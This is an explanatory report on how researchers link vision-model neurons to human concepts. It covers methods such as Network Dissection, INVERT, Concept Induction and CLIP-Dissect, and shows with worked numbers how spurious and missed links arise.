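# Controlling spurious links between neurons and concepts in vision models

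## What a link between a neuron and a concept claims, and how it can be wrong

An image network is a program that turns the pixels of a picture into an output, such as the class "bus" or "cougar". Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit a large collection of labelled pictures, but it doesn't explain how the finished network works. To find out, researchers often start with the smallest parts, the neurons, and name each one after whatever makes it respond, such as "car" or "striped". Many of these names are wrong. A neuron labelled "car" may respond to the road under the car, or the dataset behind the label may list a car in pictures where a van hides it completely.

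### Neurons, channels and activation maps

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. In a convolutional network, a long-established design for images, a set of weights called a channel slides over the whole picture and produces a number at every position. The resulting grid of numbers, called an activation map, shows where in the picture the channel responded. Researchers who need one number per image usually take the map's average or maximum (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*).

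*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a wider definition, in which a unit is anything that yields one number from an input: a neuron, a channel, a weighted mix of neurons, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites those activations as a longer list of numbers, with as few as possible above zero for any one picture, and then rebuilds the original activations from the list. In practice people call all of these units "neurons", and the definitions below fit each of them.

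The hope that single neurons have nameable functions is older than artificial networks. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) traces it to the "single neuron doctrine" of the anatomist Cajal, and to experiments in the 1950s that found nerve cells that fired reliably at dots on a contrasting background, or at lines of one orientation and width. If artificial networks work in a similar way, a list of named neurons would show what each part of the network detects. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) want to use such a list to tell, from the activations alone, what a network has detected in a new picture.

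Giving a neuron the wrong name can do harm. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model that predicts pneumonia. The explanation for its prediction cites a neuron named "lung opacity", but the neuron responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. A doctor who believes the name has a false reason to trust the diagnosis.

A link is the claim that a neuron responds to a concept, where a concept is any property that people can name and check in an image, such as an object, a part, a material or a colour. The claim covers only what activates the neuron, not what the rest of the network does with the activation. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) raises this as an objection to the best-known naming method, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Network Dissection* (2017). It argues that a match between a unit and a concept does not reveal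 whether removing the unit would change how the network handles that concept. The objection is correct, but it limits what anyone can do with a true link and gives no reason to think the link false.

### Counting images

Researchers check a link using a set of images called the probing dataset. They run each image through the network and record the neuron's activation, which produces a list called the activation vector. A second list, the concept vector, has a 1 for each image that contains the concept and a 0 for each image that does not. These labels may come from an annotated dataset, paid raters or another model. Oikarinen and colleagues also allow fractions, such as the share of raters who saw the concept, and round them to 0 or 1, with one half as the threshold.

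Activations are continuous, so somebody has to choose a threshold above which the neuron counts as active. One common choice is to call it active on the 5% of images where its activation is highest. After that, every image falls into one of four cells. Yan and colleagues use a made-up "regular" concept in their simulations, and their probabilities give these counts for 10,000 images:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
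|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 300 | 200 |
| Neuron not active | 200 | 9,300 |

This table gives four measures. The concept share, P(concept | active), is the fraction of active images that contain the concept. The response rate, P(active | concept), is the fraction of images with the concept that activate the neuron. The false response rate, P(active | no concept), is the fraction of images without the concept that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images with both activation and the concept, divided by the number with at least one.

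IoU is tied to concept share and response rate. The images with at least one of the two number "active" plus "concept" minus "both". Dividing through by "both" gives

1/IoU = 1/(concept share) + 1/(response rate) − 1

so IoU can never exceed the smaller of the two, and a link needs both to be high to score well. The same sums work for pixels in place of images. Bau and colleagues count them that way, treating each channel as if its job were to outline the concept in the picture.

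Yan and colleagues also simulate a rare concept, present in 10 of 10,000 images. The neuron is active on 9 of those 10 images and on 491 of the other 9,990.

| Measure | Regular concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concept share | 300/500 = 60% | 9/500 = 1.8% |
| Response rate | 300/500 = 60% | 9/10 = 90% |
| False response rate | 200/9,500 = 2.1% | 491/9,990 = 4.9% |
| IoU | 300/700 = 43% | 9/501 = 1.8% |

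Someone who looked only at the response rate would prefer the link to the rare concept. Yet on 98% of the images that activate that neuron, the concept is absent. The false response rate gives little warning, because 4.9% of a very large number of images is still a lot of images. Write p for the fraction of images that contain the concept, r for the response rate and f for the false response rate. Then

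concept share = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

and as p shrinks, the second term of the denominator takes over.

The share of a neuron's detections that are wrong depends on how common the concept is, as well as on how often the neuron responds to images without it. Dalal and colleagues link neuron 62 of their network to "buffet". With the threshold at 20% of the highest recorded activation, the neuron is active on 12.374% of their non-buffet images from Google. They conclude that when the neuron is active on a new picture, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.374% of cases. But that figure is only the false response rate. Suppose 10 pictures in 1,000 show a buffet and the neuron responds to all ten. It would also respond to about 122 of the other 990, so about 92% of its detections would be wrong. The false response rate also varies by dataset. On ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, Dalal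 and colleagues measured 25.8% for the same neuron at the same threshold.

### "Precision" and "recall" in opposite senses

Most papers call two of these measures precision and recall, but they disagree on which is which. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the neuron's activation as the truth and the concept as a prediction of it, so they call P(concept | active) recall, meaning the share of the neuron's activity that the concept accounts for. Dalal and colleagues treat the concept as the truth and the neuron as its detector, so their recall is P(active | concept). In an appendix, Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is arbitrary and that swapping the roles swaps precision and recall.

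The definitions vary even within one group. In the later paper by Yan and colleagues, the same three researchers define recall as P(active | concept) and precision as P(concept | active). A sentence such as "the label has high recall" is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows which formula was used. From here on, this report replaces both terms with "concept share" and "response rate", which are clumsier but have only one meaning each.

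### A false link, a shortcut and a neuron with several concepts

Researchers built the Waterbirds dataset to study misleading backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the researchers cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another, so that 95% of waterbirds in the training images appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

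Suppose a neuron responds only to water, and is tested on 1,000 waterbirds, 950 of them on water, and 1,000 landbirds, 50 of them on water. It is active on those 950 waterbirds and 50 landbirds. For the concept "waterbird", this gives a concept share of 95%, a response rate of 95% and an IoU of 90%. The link is false despite these excellent scores, because the neuron does not respond to anything about the bird. *Inference Dynamics* also describes a swap that would expose the false link, in which each bird gets a background of the opposite kind while its own pixels stay the same. The neuron would stop responding to the 950 waterbirds that had been on water and start responding to the 950 landbirds that had been on land.

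The link from this neuron to "water" is true, but the classifier may misuse it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when it connects the target to a feature irrelevant to the task, and calls it a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Relevance depends on what people want the classifier to do. If they wanted it to sort birds by habitat, the water would be relevant and the shape of the bird would not. So whether a water neuron feeds a shortcut depends on the classifier's purpose, but the link to "water" is true regardless.

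There is decent evidence that real networks contain neurons of this sort. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much each pixel of the Waterbirds images contributed to the activation of each of the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a standard image network. It then ranked the neurons by how far the bird's pixels outweighed the background's. A simple classifier that used all the neurons reached 60.2% accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, while one that used only the 100 neurons most concentrated on the bird reached 67.7%. Dropping neurons did not help with a different network, DINOv2, perhaps because its neurons mix bird and background. The experiment only estimates which parts of an image activate a neuron, so it cannot show that any one neuron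 responds to water in particular.

*B-cos Networks* (2022) reports that the 500 images that most activate neuron 341 of one network consistently contain text, either in the scene or laid over it as a watermark. Those images come from only a fraction of the classes, which makes watermarks useful for guessing the class. The neuron's link to "text" looks true, but most people would not want a classifier to depend on it.

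Many papers use "spurious" to describe the relation between a feature and a class, rather than between a neuron and a concept. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) showed crowd workers the most activating images for 1,160 pairs of a neuron and a class. The workers judged 160 pairs spurious, meaning that the neuron picked out a separate object or the background. A neuron in one of those pairs can still be correctly named. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which studies probes (classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a concept), uses the word in a sense closer to the one needed for links. It calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if the feature predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it, as water does for "waterbird".

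Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. If half of the images that activate a neuron show cats and the other half show the fronts of cars, the link to "cat" is true but incomplete, and its concept share is only 50%. The word "pets" covers both concepts for a neuron that is active on dogs and cats, an example from Oikarinen and colleagues, but no such word covers cats and car fronts. A method that keeps a single label per neuron, as *Network Dissection* does, will therefore lose one of the two true links.

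Sparse autoencoders are supposed to separate such mixtures, but whether they do so in vision models is unsettled. Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset. In 23 of them, a measure of overlap between the features was at its maximum, which they take as a first sign that the features remain polysemantic. This is weak evidence, because their main finding is that such measures don't agree with one another or with a score modelled on human explanations. Some features do seem to have a clear subject. For example, most of the 16 people in their survey named one feature "water", as did a language model.

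### Spurious links and missed links

A link is spurious if the data supports it but the neuron does not respond to the concept's appearance, as when the water neuron is linked to "waterbird". Spurious links can also arise when the labels list an object hidden by something else in the picture. A missed link is a true link that the procedure never proposes or wrongly rejects, such as "cat" for the neuron that also responds to cars.

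Some spurious links are visible in the two-by-two table. In the typical case, which Oikarinen and colleagues describe, the most activating images all share a concept, but many other images with that concept don't activate the neuron, so the concept share is high and the response rate is low. The water neuron's spurious link is hardly visible in the table, because the type of bird almost always matches the background in the training images. "Water" will score slightly higher than "waterbird" if the dataset has labels for water, but otherwise "waterbird" may well be the best match available. Bau and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a unit cannot score well for a concept missing from their data.

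Singla and Feizi found a neuron whose most activating images showed both a cougar and wires. A heatmap of the activation covered both, so it was unclear which one the neuron responded to. They then altered the picture to increase the activation, which made it clear that the neuron responded to the wires.

Stricter rules remove spurious links, but they usually remove true ones too, because the scores of the two overlap. The earlier neuron for cats and car fronts has a concept share of 50% for "cat". Suppose another neuron responds to roads, and 60% of its active images happen to contain a car. A cutoff of 40% accepts both the true link "cat" and the false link "car", a cutoff of 70% rejects both, and a cutoff between 50% and 60% keeps only the false one. No cutoff keeps only the true link. New information, such as pictures of roads without cars, can separate the two, but it takes effort to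 collect, and for some pairs of concepts there is little to find.

Researchers first propose links, decide when a partly hidden object counts as present, and set the threshold for calling a neuron active. They then score each link and accept or reject it. They can put the accepted links to a harder test by changing the image and checking whether the activation changes too.

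## Proposing links from labelled images

Most automatic methods for naming a neuron are based on a procedure that Bau and colleagues published in 2017. Researchers run labelled pictures through the network, compare the neuron's activations with the labels for every concept on a list, and propose the concept that fits best. Later methods changed the list, the way of scoring how well a concept fits, or the search, but kept the comparison. None of them can propose a name that the list does not supply, so the choice of labels limits which true links they can find.

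### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* uses a probing dataset called Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five older collections. Broden covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels mark individual pixels, but a scene or texture label applies to the whole image. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues dropped any concept with fewer than ten images.

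For each channel, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's activation map.
2. Pool the activations from all positions in all images and find the threshold T that only 0.5% of them exceed, so that P(activation > T) = 0.005. Each channel gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest values. Pixels that reach T count as active.
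4. For each concept, calculate a single IoU from the pixels of the whole dataset.
5. Propose the concept with the highest IoU, and call the channel a detector for it if the IoU exceeds 0.04, or 4%.

The five collections don't label the same things, so step 4 uses only images with at least one label from the concept's category. For example, an image with no material labels doesn't count against "wood".

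A small example shows how this can go wrong. Take an image of 4 by 4 pixels and a channel that responds to wheels. Its activation map has only 2 by 2 positions, with an activation of 8 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 4. Interpolation gives these values, shown with the labels of the pixels:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
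| Row 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 1.5 (car) | 4.5 (car) | 6 (car) |
| Row 4 | 0 | 2 (car) | 6 (car) | 8 (car, wheel) |

Four pixels reach the threshold, all of them on the car. The car covers six pixels, so the IoU for "car" is 4/6, or 67%. The wheel covers one pixel, so the IoU for "wheel" is 1/4, or 25%. The procedure therefore names the channel "car". The enlarged map is blurry, so the active patch extends from the wheel onto the bodywork, which favours the larger object. Real maps are coarse too. In a 7 by 7 map, a common size for the last layer, each position covers about 2% of the picture.

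More images can correct the mistake. Suppose a second image shows a six-pixel car with its wheels outside the frame, and the channel stays inactive. The IoU for "car" drops to 4/12, or 33%. A third image of the same kind lowers it to 4/18, or 22%, and "wheel" becomes the best match. But if nearly every car in the dataset shows its wheels, the false link remains.

### What the two constants let through

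A cutoff of 4% is very low. By the formula that ties IoU to concept share and response rate, a link reaches it when both are only 7.7%, which means that 92% of the active pixels lie outside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that their comparisons between networks are insensitive to the cutoff. Changing it changes the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. This is a good reason to trust the order, but it doesn't show whether any particular link is true.

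The two constants also interact with the size of the concept. If a channel is active on 0.5% of the pixels counted, simple arithmetic gives the following limits:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Concept share needed for an IoU of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% | out of reach |
| 0.1% | 20% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 11.5% |
| 10% | 5% | 81% |
| 20% | 2.5% | out of reach |

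A channel that is active only on sky would therefore fail the test if sky covered more than 12.5% of the pixels. So IoU favours the car over its wheel, but it misses true links to very large concepts and very small or rare ones. The exact limits vary in practice because the share of active pixels differs between the subsets of images that step 4 uses.

Bau and colleagues checked their labels with paid raters. For each channel of AlexNet, an early image network, the raters saw 15 images with the most active patches highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only channels that people had already been able to name, so they overstate how accurate the labels are overall. The raters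 also never saw images of cars that failed to activate a "car" channel, so the check tests concept share but barely tests the response rate.

Some of the procedure's labels that differ from people's look like spurious links. For example, the procedure named one channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". If the person was right, the channel responds to any such lines, which in Broden happen to appear in crosswalks.

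An experiment by Bau and colleagues gives better evidence that the lenient cutoff does not produce most of the links. They replaced the 256 channels of one layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures preserve all the information in the layer, and the cutoff was the same, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Single channels therefore match concepts better than random mixtures do. The remaining 20% is harder to interpret, since a mixture may match a concept by chance or because one of its channels responds to that concept.

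### Formulas with AND, OR and NOT

One word is often too crude to describe a neuron. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the masks, the 0.5% threshold and the IoU score, but allowed the name to be a logical formula. The mask for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" contains every water or river pixel that isn't blue, so the formula's IoU can be computed as for a single concept.

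Mu and Andreas use a beam search because there are too many formulas to try them all. The 1,105 concepts in their data already give about 2.4 million formulas of the types "A OR B", "A AND B" and "A AND NOT B". The search first scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then joins each of these to every concept on the list, keeps the best ten results, and repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

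"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" tested this on the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a small standard network, trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU of the best name rose from 5.9% for single concepts to 9.9% for formulas of up to ten concepts. For one channel, the single-concept name was "bullring", with an IoU of 5%. A ten-concept formula that included tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields reached 17%. The channel apparently responds to sports grounds in general, so "bullring" was true but far too narrow.

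Formulas with OR can also recover links that are lost when a neuron is given only one name. The neuron for cats and car fronts would be labelled "cat OR car". Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen channels and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% of the channels responded to at least some unrelated things.

Formulas can still contain spurious links when the label set lacks the right word. The best formula for one channel was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but a person looking at the pictures found that the channel responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. All three links in the formula were spurious. Of the 88 channels judged meaningful, 28 had formulas like this one, whose words had no obvious connection in meaning. Mu and Andreas warn that a missing explanation does not prove that the network lacks the concept.

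Longer formulas bring a problem of their own, which is that they can fit noise. Suppose the current formula has an overlap of I pixels with the activation and a union of U pixels. Joining on a new concept with OR, where the new concept covers d other pixels and i of them are active, changes the score to

IoU = (I + i) / (U + d − i)

This is an improvement whenever i/(d − i) is greater than I/U. If the current IoU is 6%, adding the new concept raises it when at least 5.7% of the concept's pixels are active. For a concept with ten equally large examples in the dataset, that is little more than half of one example. A single chance overlap is therefore enough, and each round of the search tests more than a thousand concepts.

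The rise in average IoU is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Because the search can choose not to add a concept, allowing longer formulas cannot lower the score on the images it searches. Mu and Andreas also found that 42% of the single names belonged to just one channel, compared with 97% of the formulas of length three and all of those of length ten. They take this as a sign that channels are highly specialised, but with so many formulas available, two channels would rarely get the same one even if the later terms were pure noise. Noise terms would also make some channels appear to respond to unrelated things, which would inflate the 31% figure.

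Some formulas have passed a more demanding check. For example, one channel that contributes to the class "swimming hole" has a formula for non-blue water. When Mu and Andreas turned the water in a picture blue, several networks changed their prediction to "grotto". This is consistent with the formula, but a change in the final prediction does not isolate the channel's effect.

### INVERT

Outlining objects pixel by pixel is slow and expensive. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, a method that requires only labels for the concepts each image contains. It needs no activation threshold and also works for neurons that have no activation map.

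The method reduces the neuron's response to one number per image, usually the average of the map. For a given concept, it pairs every image that has the concept with every image that doesn't. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the fraction of these pairs in which the image with the concept has the higher activation. Suppose the neuron's activations are 9 and 4 on two images with dogs, and 6, 2 and 1 on three without. The 9 is higher than all three activations without dogs and the 4 is higher than two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is the value expected by chance. INVERT proposes the concept, or the formula from a beam search, with the highest AUC.

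Combining one label per image takes much less computation than combining masks, but the method still depends on a labelled dataset. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the method also takes more computation than CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model trained on images and text instead of labels.

Bykov and colleagues tested how often INVERT finds the right name by applying it to the output neurons of classifiers, whose correct names are known. On three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, INVERT recovered the correct class for 73% to 87% of the neurons, compared with 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. That comparison is unfair to Network Dissection, because these neurons have no activation maps and the masks came from rectangles drawn around the objects. On two networks that do produce maps, the methods were almost level, at 99% against 95% on one and 95% each on the other. INVERT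 still misnamed about a quarter of the output neurons of ResNet-18, even though the list of candidate names included the right word, which is not guaranteed for hidden neurons.

In most of their experiments, Bykov and colleagues used labels from ImageNet, which gives each image a single class. They added 473 broader categories, such as "truck" for several kinds of truck, but the labels still leave out whatever else is in the picture. INVERT could not have used such labels to find the wires beside the cougar, a colour, or a part of an object.

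INVERT first labelled one neuron in ResNet-18 "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues suspected that ImageNet networks respond to Chinese watermarks, so they added 100 images, half overlaid with Chinese text and half with Latin text. The best label then changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The neuron is one of the three with the greatest weight for the class "carton". Fifty correctly labelled images were enough to replace a spurious link with a true one, but Bykov and colleagues had to suspect the watermarks before they could choose which images to add.

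AUC has a weakness for rare concepts. Take a concept present in 50 of 50,000 images, which is the size of an ImageNet class in their data, and suppose each of the 50 has a higher activation than 99% of the other images. The AUC is 0.99. Yet about 500 images without the concept rank above all 50, so any threshold low enough to include the 50 gives a concept share of about 9%. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that the highest AUC usually goes to a single narrow class. Their remedy is a gating rule that admits only concepts present in at least a chosen fraction of the images. For one neuron, the search produced

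- "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", covering 0.3% of the images, with an AUC of 0.96
- a formula about trucks and recreational vehicles in general, under a minimum of 0.5%, with an AUC of 0.92
- a formula about public transport and motor vehicles, under a minimum of 1%, with an AUC of 0.82.

Raising the minimum number of labelled images a concept must appear in removes narrow concepts that score well on a few images, but it also rules out a true link to any concept that falls below the minimum.

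Formulas make the weakness worse. In the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average AUC of INVERT's names rose from 0.896 for single concepts to 0.997 for formulas of two concepts, while their average IoU fell from 0.6% to 0.2%. This is probably because "A AND B" can pick out a handful of images that all happen to have high activations. Separating so few images from the rest almost perfectly is little evidence of a link.

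INVERT also includes a significance test. The best IoU for a neuron is often so small that it might be due to chance. In an earlier block of the same network, the IoU of Network Dissection's best names averaged only 1.2%. AUC corresponds to a standard statistic, the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether activations on images with the concept differ from those on images without it by more than chance would explain. For one neuron, a deliberately poor name had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's names all had p-values below 0.005. But INVERT picks the best of 1,473 concepts, and about 74 would have p-values below 0.05 even if none were related to the neuron. The test can also support a false link. A neuron for water would have an extremely small p-value for "waterbird" because its activations really are associated with images of waterbirds.

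### Concept Induction

These methods use lists of one or two thousand concepts. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) takes its concepts from a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. Its method uses Concept Induction, which searches for a logical description that is true of one set of examples and false of another.

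For each neuron, they form two sets of images. The positive set contains images that activate the neuron to at least 80% of its highest activation, and the negative set contains those that reach at most 20%. A program then matches the objects annotated in each image to classes with exactly the same name in the hierarchy. If the hierarchy places "car" under "vehicle", an image with a car also counts as an image with a vehicle, although nobody annotated it that way. The program looks for the description with the highest coverage, which is the fraction of images across both sets that are either positive and fit the description or negative and don't.

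Coverage is a poor guide when the negative set is much larger than the positive set. With 20 positive and 980 negative images, a description that fits no image would have a coverage of 98%. This may be why nearly all the coverage scores in the fuller results of *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) were above 0.98, including those of labels that failed completely. The label "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new pictures of paper towels and jars activated the neuron.

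The method therefore treats each label only as a hypothesis and tests it on new images. Dalal and colleagues search Google Images for the label, run 80% of the results through the network, and confirm the label if the neuron is active on at least 80% of them. They use the remaining pictures for a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the neuron's activations on pictures found for that label with its activations on pictures found for the other labels. One neuron, labelled "cross walk", was active on 165 of 186 crosswalk pictures (89%) and easily passed the Mann–Whitney test.

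The meaning of "active" here is unclear. Dalal and colleagues state in the 2023 paper that a picture has to reach 80% of the neuron's highest activation, which is 8.72 for the crosswalk neuron. They also report that 91% of the pictures in the second test met this threshold, but the median activation they give is 4.13, well below the roughly 6.98 required. In their results, the median for pictures of other labels is exactly zero whenever fewer than half of those pictures count as active, which suggests that any activation above zero counted. If so, the response rates are correct but describe a much weaker response than the stated rule implies.

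*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025), the most recent test of the method, comes from the same research group. It repeats the procedure with a different network and collection of scenes, SUN2012. Of 64 neurons, 32 reached the required response rate of 80%, and 29 of those also passed the Mann–Whitney test. The three that failed were labelled "cars", "plant" and "field".

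Sen Sarma and colleagues compare the 32 neurons that reached the response rate in their network with the 19 that also passed the statistical test in the earlier work on ADE20K. In that earlier work, 20 neurons reached the response rate, so the proper comparisons are 32 with 20 for the response rate alone and 29 with 19 for both criteria. The newer counts are still higher, but the two networks have different designs, and 14 of the 64 neurons in the ADE20K network never became active. The study shows that the procedure yields confirmed labels on a second dataset, but it is weak evidence that the method works better there.

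Some of the confirmations are also fragile. Five of the 32 neurons had response rates below 80% in the smaller set of pictures kept for the statistical test, and three of those five had only just reached 80% in the larger set. Such drops are expected with about 20 pictures per label. If a neuron had to reach 80% in both sets and pass the statistical test, 25 would remain. A separate problem is that confirmed neurons can also respond to other things. For example, the neuron confirmed for "fence" was active on 78% of the pictures retrieved for other labels.

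Although the hierarchy has two million classes, the method can propose only the objects annotated in the images and the broader classes above them. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their neurons may respond to colours, contrasts, or the position of lines and round shapes, which the annotations don't cover.

Confirming a label with new pictures is more reliable than trusting the best match in one dataset, because a label that fits by coincidence will usually fail. It gives much less protection against concepts that occur together. The 32 confirmed neurons in the SUN2012 study have only 24 different labels, and six of the neurons share the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scenes the network learned to recognise. Other labels name typical contents of those scenes, such as "dishwasher" and "toilet tissue". A neuron that responds to kitchens in general would pass both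 tests as a "dishwasher" neuron, since people tend to photograph dishwashers in kitchens. Pictures of dishwashers in a shop or on a plain background, and of kitchens without one, could distinguish a kitchen neuron from a dishwasher neuron, but searching for the label alone won't reliably find them.

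## Proposing links with image–text and language models

With a labelled dataset, somebody has to mark each new concept in thousands of pictures. Researchers can avoid that work with a model trained on pictures and text together, which can score how well any phrase fits any picture. The list of possible names can then be as long as a dictionary. However, the scores are less reliable than labels because a picture can score highly for an object it doesn't contain.

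### Image–text scores in place of labels

Most of these methods use OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Training uses batches of N pictures with their captions, and adjusts both networks so that each picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from those of the other N − 1 captions. The CLIP score of a picture and a phrase is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which rises as the two directions get closer.

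After training, an image–text model can score an image against any phrase. To classify a photo, a program scores it against "cat", "bus" and "spoon" and picks the highest. To name a neuron, it scores every image in the probing dataset against a concept and uses the list of scores in place of the concept vector of ones and zeros. Nobody has to label the images, and adding a concept means adding a line to a text file. But the score measures how well a phrase matches the whole image, so a picture of an empty stable scores fairly high for "horse".

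### CLIP-Dissect

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, turned this idea into a method that later work often uses as a baseline. It needs the network under study, any collection of images and a list of concepts, for which they usually take the 20,000 most common English words. It has three steps:

1. Score every image against every concept with CLIP. This gives a matrix with a row for each image and a column for each concept.
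2. Run the same images through the network and record the neuron's activation on each, averaged over the activation map.
3. Compare the neuron's list of activations with each column of the matrix, and propose the concept whose column fits best.

The method is fast because it uses the same matrix for every neuron. It named all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours on the same hardware.

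The result depends heavily on how step 3 compares the two lists. Oikarinen and Weng tried four comparisons on the output neurons of ResNet-50, using the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the concept list. Averaged over four probing datasets, plain cosine similarity found the right class for 10% of the neurons, while their own measure, SoftWPMI (a softened form of weighted pointwise mutual information), found it for 77%. They suspect that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron.

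SoftWPMI looks only at the 100 images that activate the neuron most. It first converts the CLIP scores of each image into probabilities that add up to 1 over all concepts. It then multiplies a concept's probabilities across the top images, and compares this product with the average of the same product over all neurons in the layer:

score = log(product for this neuron) − log(average product over the layer)

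The second term penalises broad words that fit every neuron. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a neuron has only two top images, both of zebras:

| | "animal" | "zebra" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on each image | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Product for this neuron | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Average product over the layer | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Ratio of the two products | 1.2 | 9 |

"Animal" fits the images better, but it also fits the top images of many other neurons, so the method proposes "zebra".

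The "soft" part lets a single stray image lower a concept's score without ruling the concept out. Each top image has a weight q, which falls from 0.998 for the most activating image to 0.97 for the hundredth. An image on which the concept has probability p contributes the factor 1 − q(1 − p) to the product. If p is zero, the factor is still 0.002 for the top image and 0.03 for the hundredth.

The penalty on broad words can also hide true links. If many channels in an early layer respond to stripes, the average product for "stripes" will be high, so the penalty will count against the correct name for all of them. Oikarinen and Weng report an early neuron that the method named "zebra" although it probably just detects stripes, and another that it named "underwater" although it probably responds to blue. They attribute these errors to the difficulty of telling a concept from the objects that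 go with it, but the penalty may also have contributed.

There is reasonable evidence that CLIP scores can replace labels when the list of candidate names contains the right word. CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection were compared on the output neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using Broden's images and concept names for both. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of the neurons and Network Dissection for 44%, even though only Network Dissection used the hand-made labels. Oikarinen and Weng consider this test favourable to Network Dissection, because many of the scene classes are also Broden concepts. The choice of list also affects accuracy. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the ImageNet classes with 20,000 English words, the average similarity in meaning between the proposed and true names fell from 0.97 to 0.53, where 1 means identical.

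The correct labels for hidden neurons are unknown, so two people compared the assigned labels of 500 hidden neurons with each neuron's ten most activating images. They gave 1 point for a match and half a point for a partial match, and the average was 0.655. Like the rater check on Network Dissection, this check gives little information about the response rate. Oikarinen and Weng also looked further down the ranking and found that the labels mostly fitted the top 0.1% of images, but the top 1% and 5% often showed things only loosely related to the label. Part of this is unavoidable because ImageNet's 50,000 validation images include only 50 per class, so even a perfect detector for one class would run out of examples after the top 0.1%.

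Unlike labels, a concept's scores can track a neuron's activations even when the concept appears in none of the pictures. Oikarinen and Weng probed the output neurons of ResNet-50 with CIFAR-100, an image collection with no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It identified two heron neurons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. No method that depends on labels could do this. However, the same property can create a spurious link between a neuron that responds to roads and a concept that is absent from the pictures.

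### False links from the most activating images

A description based only on a neuron's top images can name anything those images share. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron for cartons. Cats like to sit in cartons, so many of the top images show a cat, and "cat" becomes the label. Images of cats without cartons would expose the error, but the labeller never receives them because they don't activate the neuron.

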